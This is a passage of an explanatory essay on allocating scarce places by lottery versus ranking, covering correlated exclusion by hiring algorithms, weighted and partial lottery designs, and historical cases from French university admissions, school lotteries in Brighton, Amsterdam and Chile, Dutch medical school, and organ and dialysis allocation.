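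So independent draws spread interviews more widely without creating any more jobs. That wider spread matters more if a human reader might spot a strong applicant whom the model underrated. The benefit doesn't apply to a single year of the city's training programme, because there is only one decision-maker. But exclusion can also build up over time. Jain and colleagues point out that getting one opportunity often strengthens a person's claim to the next. Someone who gets training may then get a job, and so look like a better candidate for the following programme. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm will change its rankings as people's records change, but here the records change in favour of those who have already won a place.

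They also warn against relying on accidental variety among employers' models, which may spread opportunities without giving stronger candidates the better chances they should have. If two candidates ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, for example, hiring the first outright comes closer to that than tossing a coin. Anyone who accepts Broome's theory therefore has a reason to set the chances deliberately.

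### Repeated refusals in real hiring

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measures how often one vendor's algorithms reject the same people. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. The records cover about 3.4 million people and 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The algorithms recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, and a person with a negative recommendation was unlikely to reach a human recruiter.

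Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with about 3% if the decisions were independent and every position had the average rejection rate. Among those who applied for ten, 4% got none, compared with roughly one in 6,000 under the same assumptions. The researchers' own baseline uses each position's rejection rate instead of the average, and exclusion was higher than that baseline for every number of applications. The likely cause is that pymetrics kept each applicant's results for 330 days and used most of the same games for every job. The researchers also applied their test to an earlier experiment, in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. There, repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if the decisions were independent.

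Even so, when the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. An applicant who chose among the jobs that similar people applied for would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The researchers did not measure whether the games predict performance at work, so they could not tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

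Language models may produce the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. Five firms with unrelated preferences would leave about 24% of applicants without an interview. Exclusion was somewhat higher when all the firms used models from one company, or all used the latest models, than when they picked models at random. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) also finds that correlated biases in language models lead to unequal rates of systemic exclusion in hiring.

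### Turning claims into chances

Jain and colleagues combined the worry about repeated refusals with Broome's theory. They took two conditions from Broome. A stronger claim must have a better chance than a weaker one, and every claim with any strength must have some chance. An equal lottery breaks the first condition, and ranking breaks the second.

Their lottery fills the places one at a time. In round t, person i wins with probability c_i/C_t, where c_i is the strength of that person's claim and C_t is the total of all the claims still in the draw. Suppose three people with claims of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 enter a draw for two places. The claims add up to 2, so their chances in the first round are 40%, 35% and 25%. The chances in the second round depend on who won the first.

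| First winner | Chance of this | Second-round chances of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of 0.8 | 40% | 0.7: 58.3%; 0.5: 41.7% |
| Claim of 0.7 | 35% | 0.8: 61.5%; 0.5: 38.5% |
| Claim of 0.5 | 25% | 0.8: 53.3%; 0.7: 46.7% |

The strongest claimant's overall chance is therefore 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.615 + 0.25 × 0.533, or about 0.749. The same calculation gives the other two claimants chances of about 0.700 and 0.551.

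These chances are not quite proportional to the claims. With two places, exact proportion would give 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The weakest claimant has a better chance than 0.5 because the winner of each round drops out, and the early winners tend to be the strong claimants. The two conditions would also allow a lottery that gave the strongest remaining claimant a 99.9% chance in every round and divided the rest in order of strength. They guarantee everyone some chance, but they don't require the proportionality that Broome did.

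Jain and colleagues propose a partial lottery that gives the strongest claimants their places outright and allocates the remaining k′ of the k places by lottery among the next n′ people. A larger k′ or n′ leaves more to chance. This design limits the loss from randomizing and answers Hooker's objection to weighted lotteries. However, it satisfies the two conditions only among the people in the draw, and it breaks Dwork and colleagues' condition at both edges of that group, where the chance of getting a place jumps.

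The smooth lottery of Goldberg and colleagues removes the jumps. It multiplies every score by a fixed slope, then adds the same amount to each, chosen so that the chances add up to the number of places. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. For the three claims above, a slope of 1 gives chances of 80%, 70% and 50%, while a slope of 2 gives about 93%, 73% and 33%. A steeper slope selects better candidates on average but makes small differences in score matter more. According to Goldberg and colleagues, earlier work by Bairaktari and colleagues proved that rules of this form achieve the highest total quality possible while treating similar candidates similarly.

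Such a draw needs only one random number. With the slope of 1, the three chances fill a line of length 2 when laid end to end, so that the first person covers 0 to 0.8, the second 0.8 to 1.5 and the third 1.5 to 2. The draw picks a random point between 0 and 1, adds a second point exactly 1 further along, and admits the people whose stretches contain those points. If the first point is 0.6, the second is 1.6, and the draw admits the first and third people.

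### Simulated claims and Swiss records

Jain and colleagues first tested their lotteries on 1,000 simulated people. In one setting, most claims were close to the average, and each decision-maker had places for a quarter of the people and assessed their claims with a small random error. Half the places went to the strongest claimants, and a weighted draw among the people next in line filled the rest. This lowered the expected quality of the selection by about 2%. With more than two decision-makers, it could cut the systemic exclusion rate by over 20%.

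The size of that fall depends partly on the simulation's set-up. If the decision-makers made no errors, they would all choose the same quarter of people by ranking, and the other 75% would get nothing however many decision-makers there were. The simulation also allows every decision-maker to choose the same person, which is realistic for interviews but not for full-time jobs.

The test on real data used Swiss unemployment records from 2003, restricted to 78,294 people who had received no assistance. The researchers trained models on 80% of them and selected a quarter of the rest. With ranking, precision, the share of those selected who stayed out of work for at least a year, was about 63%. When the researchers filled half the places by a weighted draw near the cut-off, precision fell by about 0.8 points. That was about 4% of the model's advantage over pure chance, which would achieve 44%.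 In a test group of about 15,700 people with about 3,900 places, it would mean about 31 fewer places for people who would stay unemployed.

Closeness to the cut-off is only a rough guide to uncertainty, so they also measured how much models disagreed. They trained 11 models, each on a random half of the training data. People whom all 11 models put in the top quarter got a place, and people whom no model put there did not. Everyone else entered a draw, weighted by the share of models that had put them in the top quarter. The table compares this method with allocating the same share of places by lottery near the cut-off, for three common types of model. Logistic regression adds up weighted characteristics, a decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and a random forest averages many trees.

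| Model | Places filled by draw | Precision with ranking | With draws based on disagreement | With draws near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

For random forests, draws based on disagreement lost 0.2 points and draws near the cut-off lost 0.6. With places for only 10% of people, however, the decision trees disagreed so much that 97.4% of the places went into the draw. Precision fell from 69.5% to 64.6%, but only to 68.3% with draws near the cut-off.

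A further method looks for people unlike anyone in the training data, since a model has little evidence about them. The researchers measured how far each person's characteristics were from those in the training data and flagged roughly the most unusual fifth. Any place that a flagged person would have won by ranking went into an equal lottery among everyone flagged. The random forest did about 0.4 points worse with this method. Only 1% of the places entered the lottery, and a fifth of all the people shared them, so each had a chance of about 1.2%. This is harsh on an unusual applicant with a very high score, who would have been certain of a place under ranking.

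Precision also measures only part of a training programme's purpose. It counts people who would have stayed unemployed without help, who may not be the people training would help most. A draw could help the city find out whom training helps most, because the city could compare trained and untrained people with similar records. *Improving on a Lottery* (2025) lists this kind of learning among the benefits that an allocator may lose by replacing an existing lottery with a fixed rule.

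On the Swiss data too, Jain and colleagues found that a small loss of precision allowed a much larger fall in systemic exclusion, although the best method varied with the type of model and the number of places. All these results were calculated from old records, and the researchers did not ask any unemployed people whether they would accept losing a place in such a draw.

### Patients whom every model rejects

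The same three researchers returned to the problem with Margaret Wang in *Allocation Multiplicity*. They begin by counting the different selections that would turn out equally well. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients qualify for a programme with 25 places, and that a model's selection includes 21 who qualify. About 2 × 10¹⁹ other selections would also include exactly 21. A hospital can't identify these in advance because it doesn't yet know who qualifies, and the researchers accept that finding them is difficult. But they argue that a set of equally good models produces only a small and unrepresentative share of these selections.

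The researchers tested this on data designed to resemble the records of a large American hospital. Patients qualified if they had a certain number of chronic illnesses in the following year. The researchers produced many equally good models in four ways, such as changing the training data or the characteristics used. Two selections based on these models usually agreed on about 95% of patients, compared with about 75% for two selections drawn at random from all equally good selections. Depending on the method, 10% to 30% of qualified patients got no place under any of the models.

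This weakens Creel and Hellman's suggestion that each decision-maker pick a model at random from the Rashomon set. If nearly all the models reject the same patient, it doesn't matter much which one the hospital picks. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the number of good models matters less than how far their predictions overlap, and that multiplicity may be much less severe than worst-case analysis suggests. When predictions overlap more, fewer people can complain that an equally good model would have chosen them, but choosing models at random also helps fewer of the people the usual model rejects.

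*Allocation Multiplicity* reports that drawing lots for a quarter of the places near the cut-off beat every method based on multiple models on each of its fairness measures, with a performance loss of around 1%. Its detailed results are less uniform. One measure was how much sicker the selected Black patients were than the selected White patients, which shows whether Black patients had to be sicker to get in. When there were places for a quarter of patients and 55% qualified, the draw left a larger gap than two of the four model-based methods. When there were places for half and 55% again qualified, the draw lowered precision by about two points.

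A narrow lottery also gives no chance to patients whom every model places well below the cut-off. All the models gave Black patients systematically lower scores than equally sick White patients. To help patients that far below the cut-off, the hospital would need better data or a much wider draw.

### Alternatives to a draw

One alternative is for the system to abstain. *Allocation Multiplicity* describes work by Cooper and colleagues in which a group of models makes no prediction about a person if their predictions differ too much. A human can then decide the case, perhaps with information the models lacked. In the training programme, a caseworker would decide, but if interviews don't separate the 21 borderline applicants either, the caseworkers still have to choose six of them. Jain and colleagues don't think inconsistent human judgement can replace a lottery. Judges disagree with one another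 and with their own past decisions, but social biases can still concentrate the bad outcomes on people from marginalized groups.

The case for human review is stronger where people aren't competing with each other, as in the criminal courts. Equally good models can disagree about a defendant too, but Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their proposal.

The allocator could also average many models, so that the result depends less on an accident of training in any one of them. A related approach takes two models that disagree and uses the cases where they differ to build a more accurate one. Both approaches still end with a score and a cut-off, so applicants at 0.499 and 0.501 still get different results. In the hospital data, the averaged model chose noticeably older patients than a random selection of equal quality did. Hedden and Raghavan are more optimistic about averaging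 in hiring. They argue that one combined model can do at least as well as many separate ones, and often better, though they are unsure whether firms could build it. But if every employer used the same combined model, it would reject the same people everywhere.

A third approach is to work out the randomized rule and then turn it into a fixed one. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) examines a method for this that Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan proposed in 2019. One motive is security. If a randomized filter is right 99% of the time, somebody who can try 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting past it at least once. Another is consistency, since a randomized rule might give the same person different answers on different days. Cotter and colleagues' method uses a formula to give each applicant a threshold that looks random but never changes. Applicants whose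 probability of acceptance under the randomized rule is above their threshold always get a yes. Over a large group, the number of acceptances comes out close to what the lottery would have produced.

The drawback is that two nearly identical applicants can have completely different thresholds. If each has about a 50% chance of acceptance, they get opposite answers about half the time. An ordinary lottery can also separate them, but this method makes the difference permanent. Wu and colleagues prove that, judged by the answers people actually get, it can treat similar people almost as unfairly as possible.

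They also consider drawing a single threshold for everybody. The applicants at 0.499 and 0.501 would then get different answers only if the threshold fell between them, which happens 0.2% of the time. But if 100 applicants each had a 25% chance, a single threshold would admit all of them a quarter of the time and nobody otherwise, so it wouldn't work for a city with 25 places. Their compromise is a formula that usually gives similar people the same threshold. They prove that no finite set of yes-or-no rules can meet the similarity condition perfectly, but with 1,000 rules the unavoidable gap can be as small as a tenth of a percentage point.

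A fixed formula of this kind can also recreate the problem that worried Creel and Hellman. If five employers bought the same model and formula from one vendor, an applicant with an unlucky threshold would face that same threshold at all five. To avoid this, each employer would need its own formula or its own draw.

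## School and university places: lotteries kept, fought over and abolished

For several years until 2017, France used lotteries to fill university courses that had too many applicants. It then switched to ranking applicants by their school records, but in October 2026, after mass protests by school students, the government promised to replace that system too. People deciding whether an AI system should leave some decisions to chance would face the same choice between a draw that anyone can understand and a ranking that few applicants can check.

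### How the French algorithm ended in a draw

French law lets anyone who has passed the *baccalauréat*, the exam at the end of secondary school, enrol at a university. If a course had too many applicants, the Education Code let officials choose among them on only three grounds, which were where they lived, their family situation and their own preferences. School grades were not on the list. Applicants listed their choices on a national website, Admission Post-Bac (APB), and an algorithm sorted them. According to AP-HP's *Conseil d'Etat, 22 décembre 2017, n° 410561* (2017), a legal summary from the Paris public hospitals, a ministry circular of 24 April 2017 set this order:

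1. Applicants who lived or had passed the *baccalauréat* in the university's education district came first.
2. Within each of the two resulting groups, those who had placed the course higher among their choices of ordinary university courses came first.
3. Among those still level, the algorithm compared how high the course stood among all their choices.
4. Applicants who had a partner or dependants then came ahead of those who had neither.
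5. If applicants were still tied for the last places, a draw decided.

Suppose a sports science course has 200 places and 1,000 applicants. Of these, 600 are local, 400 of the locals made the course their first choice, and ten of those 400 have a partner or children. Those ten get in, and the other 390 enter a draw for the remaining 190 places, with about a 49% chance each. The other 600 applicants have no chance. The draw is the last of five steps, but it fills 95% of the places because the first four leave 390 applicants tied.

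Sports science was the subject under most pressure. Le Journal du Dimanche's *Après le bac, la grande loterie de la fac* (2017) reported that it had about 33,000 requests for 17,000 places and had used draws since 2013. According to a written question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, administrative courts in Bordeaux, Paris and Nantes had all held the practice illegal in June 2016. The outgoing government tried to make it official with the circular, which it published between the two rounds of the 2017 presidential election.

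### Opponents who wanted opposite things

The two main student unions, Fage and Unef, objected that the government was introducing selection instead of paying for more places. Olivier Dassault, a member of parliament, wanted applicants ranked by grades, which the unions would also have disliked. In *Question écrite n° 104004* (Dassault, 2017), he called the circular an attack on meritocracy because it ignored applicants' results and abilities.

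Doctors' organizations also objected when it looked as if the draw would be used for medicine. One union called the method "inique" (iniquitous), according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *APB J-8*. In the Paris region, 1,004 applicants for the first year of medical studies were on a waiting list. The president of a national confederation of medical unions told Le Journal du Dimanche that a draw would be particularly unjust because students already faced a competitive exam to enter the second year. After a crisis meeting of ministries, deans and unions, the universities admitted everyone on the list and used video links to show lectures in extra halls.

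The prospect of a draw embarrassed officials into finding a thousand places, rather than making the shortage look acceptable. Sports science applicants were less fortunate. After four years of draws, Fage expected about 14,000 of them to miss out on their first choice that year.

The draw was unpopular in two polls in autumn 2017. *Les Français et la sélection à l'université* (Lama and Mercier, 2017) reported one of them, an Ipsos survey of 2,180 people aged 16 to 75. Given two descriptions of the draw, 80% chose "a deeply unjust solution" and 20% chose the least unjust method available in the circumstances. Among parents of university students, 87% chose the harsher description. The question had no middle answer for people who thought the draw slightly unfair, and a person could reasonably have agreed with both descriptions.

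The second poll used a different question and got a similar result. Elabe's *Les Français et la réforme de l’enseignement supérieur* (2017) found that 82% favoured abolishing the draw for ordinary university courses. This was the most popular of the six reforms Elabe listed, but at least 70% supported each of the other five, so some of the support for abolition may have been for reform in general.

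The Ipsos survey also asked which criteria should decide who gets a place when places run short. Applicants' motivation, their marks in certain subjects and the subjects they had taken were each acceptable to between 84% and 92% of respondents. Only 47% accepted living nearby, which was APB's first criterion, and 39% accepted social criteria such as holding a grant. So people objected to more than the last step of the algorithm. They wanted the choice to depend on applicants' studies or motivation, and none of APB's criteria took these into account.

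Many people may not have realized how much depended on luck. When asked what mattered most for getting into the course of one's choice, 36% of respondents said a taste for work and 10% said luck. Le Guellec (2017), in *Sélection à l'université*, took this to mean that the French struggled to imagine such an unjust method deciding anyone's future. A simpler explanation is that most courses had enough room and never held a draw.

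At a later hearing in the Assemblée nationale, one speaker defended APB's software and said the anger was about the selection method officials had built into it. For some courses with limited places, nobody had supplied a ranking based on the students or the course, so the system had to draw lots. The speaker admitted that it had been hard to get people to accept this.

### What the Conseil d'État decided

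Three associations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the circular. In June 2017, an interim judge refused to suspend it because the matter was not urgent, according to AFP's *Le Conseil d'Etat ne suspend pas le tirage au sort à l'université* (2017). The court gave its full ruling on 22 December 2017, after that year's draws.

The court allowed draws only in exceptional cases and among a limited number of people. As AP-HP quotes the judgment, no law or legal principle prevented officials from using a draw to separate tied applicants. But the Education Code gave applicants a right to a place at the university of their choice in their own district, and listed the only three grounds on which officials could restrict that right. If draws settled most cases, chance would in effect become a fourth ground. The minister therefore had to apply the three listed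 grounds in a way that guaranteed draws would stay within those limits.

The circular failed that test. In many courses, it had left several hundred applicants tied for the last places. The court annulled it but let students who had already enrolled keep their places, except in cases already before the courts.

On this reasoning, the ministry could have kept the draw by making its other criteria finer. Measuring the distance from each applicant's home to the university in metres, for example, would have left very few ties. That would probably have met the court's test, even though a few hundred metres have nothing to do with who should study sports science. An AI score with six decimal places would pass just as easily, and for an equally poor reason. The judgment is therefore a weak guide to draws within a borderline band. It also depends on the wording of one French statute, and the court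 did not say how many people would be too many for a draw.

By then the government had already decided to abolish the draw, as part of the student plan that Elabe polled people about in October. After the ruling, the higher education minister, Frédérique Vidal, repeated that the new system would exclude draws, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le Conseil d’État enterre le tirage au sort dans les filières*. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, had separately objected in August that an algorithm alone was deciding who got a place. In its legal newsletter, the Ministère de l'Éducation nationale (2018) wrote that the regulator's decision had forced it to redesign APB and that the court's ruling had made it impossible to go back.

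### Parcoursup and the return of ranking

The replacement, Parcoursup, opened in 2018. Applicants list their choices without ranking them, and a commission for each course ranks the applicants by their school records. According to *Mission flash sur Parcoursup* (Courbon and Gumbs, 2026), a review by two members of parliament, a commission may have thousands of files to read, so it usually relies on a formula, known in France as a local algorithm, for at least a first sort. The platform adjusts the list slightly to meet quotas for grant holders and for local applicants, then makes offers in order down the list.

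The national part of the software is public, but most of the local formulas are not. Courbon and Gumbs found that these formulas often use criteria beyond those that courses display on the platform. In the earlier Ipsos survey, 61% of people wanted the same criteria everywhere if universities were going to select, and only 22% wanted each university to choose its own.

Courbon and Gumbs judged Parcoursup a technical success that had missed its social aims. Selecting students by their school record had not reduced the number who failed or changed course, and it had done little to reduce inequality, because school results already reflect it. They recommended publishing the local formulas and hiding the name of each applicant's school.

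Applicants have mixed views. CSA's *Baromètre Parcoursup 2025* (2025) surveyed 1,005 people who had just left school and applied through Parcoursup, using addresses supplied by the ministry.

| Description of Parcoursup | Share who said it applied |
|---|---|
| Stressful | 84% |
| Clear | 76% |
| Reliable | 66% |
| Transparent | 53% |
| Fair, treating all candidates equitably | 34% |

In the same survey, only 34% called the procedure fair, although 73% of those who had won a place were satisfied with the answers they received. Many people who did well out of the system therefore didn't call it fair. The course pages had helped 75% understand the criteria, by their own account, so at least 41% of the whole sample had this help and still did not call the procedure fair. Publishing criteria may be necessary for people to accept a ranking, but on these figures it isn't sufficient. Applicants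 may also have learned little from the published criteria if the formulas went beyond them.

In autumn 2026 the complaints became a political crisis. School students had been blocking schools since September over class sizes, teaching and funding, and Parcoursup became one of their targets. Between 400 and 500 schools were still blocked on 5 October (Carbonnet, 2026, *Algorithmes « discriminatoires », système « opaque et hypocrite »*), and senators were denouncing the system as opaque. Workers angry about living costs joined the protests, and serious rioting broke out on 17 October. On 26 October the government promised to replace Parcoursup in 2028 (Adamson and Corbet, 2026, *France promises to replace its university admissions after riots*). From 2027, courses must publish more detailed criteria and give rejected applicants reasons on request.

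In *Parcoursup* (Alayrangues, 2026), the French computer science society blamed the shortage of places, not the ranking, and argued that no matching software can create more. More than 91% of applicants received an offer in 2026, two-thirds of applicants on the first day. But the society agreed with the complaint about secrecy. It quoted the admissions platform's own ethics committee, which had asked for minimal transparency about rankings and rejections for eight years and thought the lack of it fed suspicion wherever applicants competed for places. The students also asked for 250,000 extra places, and the government offered 15,000.

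The 20% who called the draw the least unjust method can't be compared with the 34% who called Parcoursup fair to show that people prefer ranking. Ipsos asked the general public to choose between two descriptions of one step, while CSA asked applicants about a whole procedure eight years later. Neither pollster asked people to choose between a draw and a ranking they couldn't inspect. In 2017 the French rejected an open draw in favour of the ranking by merit they imagined. They then got a ranking that was partly secret, and many of them disliked that too. The government's promises in October were for clearer criteria and more places, not for a return to the draw.

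The duty to give reasons may be awkward to meet, though, since the only honest reason for rejecting the first applicant below the cutoff may be a few hundredths of a mark.

### Brighton: a draw instead of distance

Brighton and Hove, on the south coast of England, had given places at its popular secondary schools to the children who lived nearest. Families who could afford it bought houses close by. In 2007 the council divided the city into catchment areas and decided that, if a school had too many applicants from its own area, it would allocate places by lottery rather than by distance. Siblings of current pupils kept their priority. Families near the most popular schools stood to lose an advantage that some had paid for, and they protested. Opponents took the plan to the national schools adjudicator, who upheld it.

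Allen, Burgess and McKenna (2013) studied the reform's first results in *The Short-Run Impact of Using Lotteries for School Admissions*. They found clear winners and losers but no significant reduction in social segregation between schools. The results depended heavily on where the council had drawn the catchment boundaries. A family could still improve its chances by moving into the right catchment area, though moving from one street to the next within it no longer helped.

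Brighton kept its lottery. Since 2012 the national admissions code has forbidden councils to use a lottery as the main criterion for all the schools in their area, though it allows one as a tie-break. The Conseil d'État drew a similar distinction in 2017. But a tie-break can decide many places in a large catchment area with one very popular school.

### Amsterdam: parents who wanted to swap

Amsterdam's pupils leave primary school with a recommendation for a particular track, such as vocational or pre-university education. They apply to secondary schools that offer it, and popular schools admit pupils by lottery. Until 2014 pupils applied to one school, and those who lost its lottery had to choose from schools that still had places. *The Performance of School Assignment Mechanisms in Practice* (De Haan, Gautier and colleagues, 2023) found that about 8% of pupils applied to a school that was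 not their favourite, presumably to avoid that risk.

In 2015 the city adopted a method called deferred acceptance. Pupils list schools in order of preference. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the best draw numbers and rejects the rest, who apply to the next school on their lists, where they may displace somebody with a worse number. This continues until nobody moves. Pupils then have no reason to hide their real preferences. But each school held its own draw, which could produce results like this one, with a single place at each school:

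| Pupil | Order of preference | Number at school A | Number at school B | Placed at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | B, A, C | 1 | 2 | A |
| Ben | A, B, C | 3 | 1 | B |
| Carla | A, B, C | 2 | 3 | C |

Anna and Ben would both be happier if they swapped places. Some parents in this position found one another and went to court for the right to swap, but the court refused. The difficulty is that a swap would give Ben a place at school A ahead of Carla, who drew a better number there. Swaps would also reward pupils for listing popular schools they didn't want so that they had something to trade.

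From 2016, Amsterdam gave each pupil a single lottery number for all schools, so no two pupils would both want to swap places afterwards. But a bad number hurts a pupil's chances at every school. De Haan and colleagues found that a single draw gives more pupils their first choice, while separate draws for each school get more pupils into one of their top two or three.

Employers who used randomized hiring software would face the same trade-off. Creel and Hellman's worry about repeated refusals supports separate draws, but Amsterdam's parents showed that separate draws cause a different grievance, because two losers can compare results and see that both could have done better. The parents objected to the lottery's design and weren't asking the city to rank children by ability within a track.

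### Chile: la tómbola

In Chile, the argument was about selecting pupils by ability. Many publicly funded schools chose pupils by interviews, tests or previous grades until a 2015 law ended most of this selection. The law also created a national admission system, which the government introduced region by region from 2016. Families rank schools, and an algorithm assigns places by deferred acceptance. If a school has too many applicants, it gives priority to siblings of current pupils, children of staff, and former pupils, and reserves a share of places for disadvantaged children. A lottery then orders the applicants within each group.

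*School Choice in Chile*, by Correa and colleagues, who helped design the admissions system, describes a round in which more than 274,000 students applied to more than 6,400 schools. Critics call the system *la tómbola*, after a fairground raffle. They were angriest about its effect on the country's famous selective public schools, such as the Instituto Nacional in Santiago, which had long admitted able children from ordinary families. Supporters replied that the old selection mostly picked children with educated parents, and that a publicly funded school shouldn't be choosing among six-year-olds at all.

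In 2019 Sebastián Piñera's government proposed a bill, *Admisión Justa* (fair admission), to let schools select by merit again. The opposition had a majority in Congress and blocked it. José Antonio Kast, a conservative whose side had wanted selection back, became president in March 2026. Until then, the draw's survival had depended at least as much on the balance of seats in Congress as on parents' opinion of it.

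### Dutch medicine: better odds for better grades

The Netherlands ran a weighted lottery for medical school for about four decades. Applicants with higher marks in their final school exams had better odds (Ketel, Leuven and colleagues, 2016, *The Returns to Medical School*). The weight was 2 for an average of at least 8.5 out of 10, fell in steps to 1 for an average between 7 and 7.5, and was 0.67 below 6.5. The best applicants could still be rejected, but they had about three times the chance of the weakest.

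In 1996 a student with an average of 9.6 lost the lottery, and the case became a national scandal. Parliament later guaranteed a place to anyone with an average of 8 or more and let medical schools choose some of their own students. It abolished the lottery from 2017, and every school then had to select its students using tests, interviews or records of other activities.

Critics objected to the new procedures because applicants could pay for coaching, and they doubted whether selection found better doctors. Mulder and colleagues (2022) concluded that selection had increased inequality of opportunity and reduced student diversity, although the title of their study adds that "lottery is no solution". One reason is that a draw can only reflect the people who apply, and they were already an unrepresentative group. From the 2023 intake, the law again allowed courses with limited places to use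 a lottery, alone or with selection.

Of the five cases, this is the closest to a lottery among people scored by a model. The applicants knew their own grades, grades were plainly relevant, and somebody with an average of 7.9 could lose to somebody with 6.4. Dutch students put up with this for decades, so such a rule can last, even if the losers did not necessarily think it fair. The first major change to the rule looks much like the partial lottery of Jain and colleagues. Parliament made that change because the public could not accept one outstanding student losing. In the training programme, admitting the 19 clear winners without a draw would avoid a similar scandal.

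### Why some draws lasted

| Lottery | What counted besides chance | What losers could do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| French universities | District, preferences, family | Take another course, if one had room | Abolished for 2018 |
| Brighton schools | Catchment area, siblings | Go to another state school | Kept |
| Amsterdam schools | Recommended track | Go to another school with the same track | Kept, with a single draw number |
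| Chilean schools | Siblings, disadvantage, other priorities | Go to a school lower on their list | Survived a repeal bill in 2019 |
| Dutch medicine | Exam grades, as weights | Take another degree or apply again | Abolished in 2017, allowed again from 2023 |

Whether the draw formally came last made little difference, since it did in both France and Brighton and only France abolished it. The number of places left when the draw begins matters more. The draw filled 190 of 200 places in the sports science example, and it would fill six of 25 in the training programme.

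Whether people thought merit was relevant seems to explain more. Brighton's draw replaced distance, and few people believe that living near a school makes a child deserve a place there. Amsterdam had already separated pupils by track. In France, most people thought marks and motivation should decide, and the algorithm used neither. Chile's dispute over the lottery was largely about whether a child's grades should count at all. A city that pays for a model to score applicants already thinks the scores matter, so the French and Dutch cases are better guides to how people would react than Brighton is.

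The losers' alternatives also mattered, but their effect is harder to isolate. A child who loses in Brighton still goes to a state school in the same city. The stakes were much higher for Dutch applicants to medical school. Ketel and colleagues compared lottery winners with losers and found that doctors earned at least 20% more than they would have in their next-best occupation, and nearly 50% more 22 years after the draw. Yet the Dutch lottery lasted much longer than the French one. Dutch losers could try again the following year, and better grades improved their odds, whereas in France working hard at school did not improve a student's chances in the draw.

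## Organs and scarce treatments: why medicine mostly queues and ranks

Dutch medical schools chose students by lottery, but Dutch hospitals don't allocate kidneys that way. Transplant systems rank patients by written rules, which a computer applies afresh to each donated organ, though people sometimes call transplantation a lottery because so much of it depends on luck. Organs are scarce enough that somebody might have considered a draw. According to *Ethics of allocation of donor organs*, about 14,000 people were on the waiting list in the countries that share organs through Eurotransplant and more than 110,000 in the United States, where 17 people a day died waiting.

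### How the rankings work

A kidney from a donor with blood group A will usually fail in a patient with group B, so every allocation system first rules out the patients whom the organ would not suit. It then has to put the rest in order.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the American rules for allocating organs. For kidneys, it sorts patients into ranked groups and then by points within each group, with one point for each year of waiting. Under a change OPTN approved in December 2019, a kidney goes first to patients registered within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital, and the closest get up to two extra points. A patient who has waited five years at the donor's own hospital would have 7 points, while one who has waited six and a half years at a hospital 250 nautical miles away would have 6.5. If nothing else separates them, the first patient gets the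 kidney despite the shorter wait.

OPTN (2024) gives each lung candidate a composite score from 0 to 100. Up to 25 points depend on how soon the patient is likely to die without a transplant, and up to 25 on how long the patient is likely to live after one. Children get 20 points, and the other 30 cover matters such as distance, height and hard-to-match blood. Time spent waiting earns no points. American lung allocation is therefore closer to a ranking by need and expected benefit than kidney allocation, which is closer to a queue.

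Eurotransplant, which covers eight countries including Germany and the Netherlands, gives kidney patients points for tissue match, waiting time, distance and the difficulty of finding a match. It also favours children and urgent cases, and corrects imbalances when one country has been sending more kidneys than it receives. In Britain, NHS Blood and Transplant puts one tier of patients first and ranks them by how hard they are to match and how long they have waited. It ranks everyone else by points for eight factors, including waiting time, age and location.

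Chance plays little or no part even in breaking ties. If two American kidney patients have equal points, the one who registered earlier comes first. Liver allocation commonly uses waiting time to separate patients with similar urgency scores, according to *Should responsibility be used as a tiebreaker in allocation*. Exact ties are rare anyway, because systems count waiting time in days. Eurotransplant also treats the absence of chance as a virtue. Its *One waiting list* describes the allocation as objective, because the list doesn't depend on which officer is on duty, and reproducible, because the same data always produce the same list. An ordinary draw would also be objective in this sense, but it wouldn't be reproducible.

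Who gets an organ doesn't depend only on the ranking. Between 2014 and 2023, about 11% of Eurotransplant's kidney-only transplants went through faster procedures, which it uses when a kidney might otherwise go to waste. Luck also matters a great deal, since nobody knows when or where a suitable donor will die. For the patients on the list, a donor's death is effectively a draw by Elster's definition. But Americans who can afford the travel can improve their chances by registering at more than one hospital.

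### The Seattle committee and Childress's reply

Doctors first faced this problem on a large scale with dialysis, not transplants. In 1960 Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, developed a tube that could stay in a patient's arm, so a machine could clean their blood repeatedly. People with failed kidneys could now live for years, but the centre that opened in Seattle in 1962 had room for only a few. Doctors ruled out patients they thought medically unsuitable. An anonymous committee of seven, including a minister, a lawyer, a banker, a housewife and a labour leader, then chose whom to treat from those who remained.

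The committee had no agreed test, so its members considered applicants' age, marital status, children, income, education, occupation, emotional stability and service to the community. *Life* magazine described their meetings in November 1962, and many readers were appalled. Critics argued that the members were rewarding people like themselves. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the public insurance scheme, to nearly everyone with kidney failure, which largely ended the need to choose. Places for French medical students also increased after an embarrassing method of selection, though that method was a draw rather than a committee's judgement.

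The ethicist James Childress gave the best-known defence of chance in *Who Shall Live When Not All Can Live?* (1970). He proposed that doctors first identify the patients with a reasonable prospect of benefit, and that treatment then be allocated among them by chance. He argued that comparing people's social worth reduces them to their roles and offends their dignity. It also damages trust, because patients who know a doctor may later judge their usefulness have a reason to hide things. He thought that people who didn't know how a committee would rate them would prefer an equal chance, and that losing a draw would hurt less than hearing that one's life was worth less than somebody else's. He allowed an exception for a person society could not do without in an emergency.

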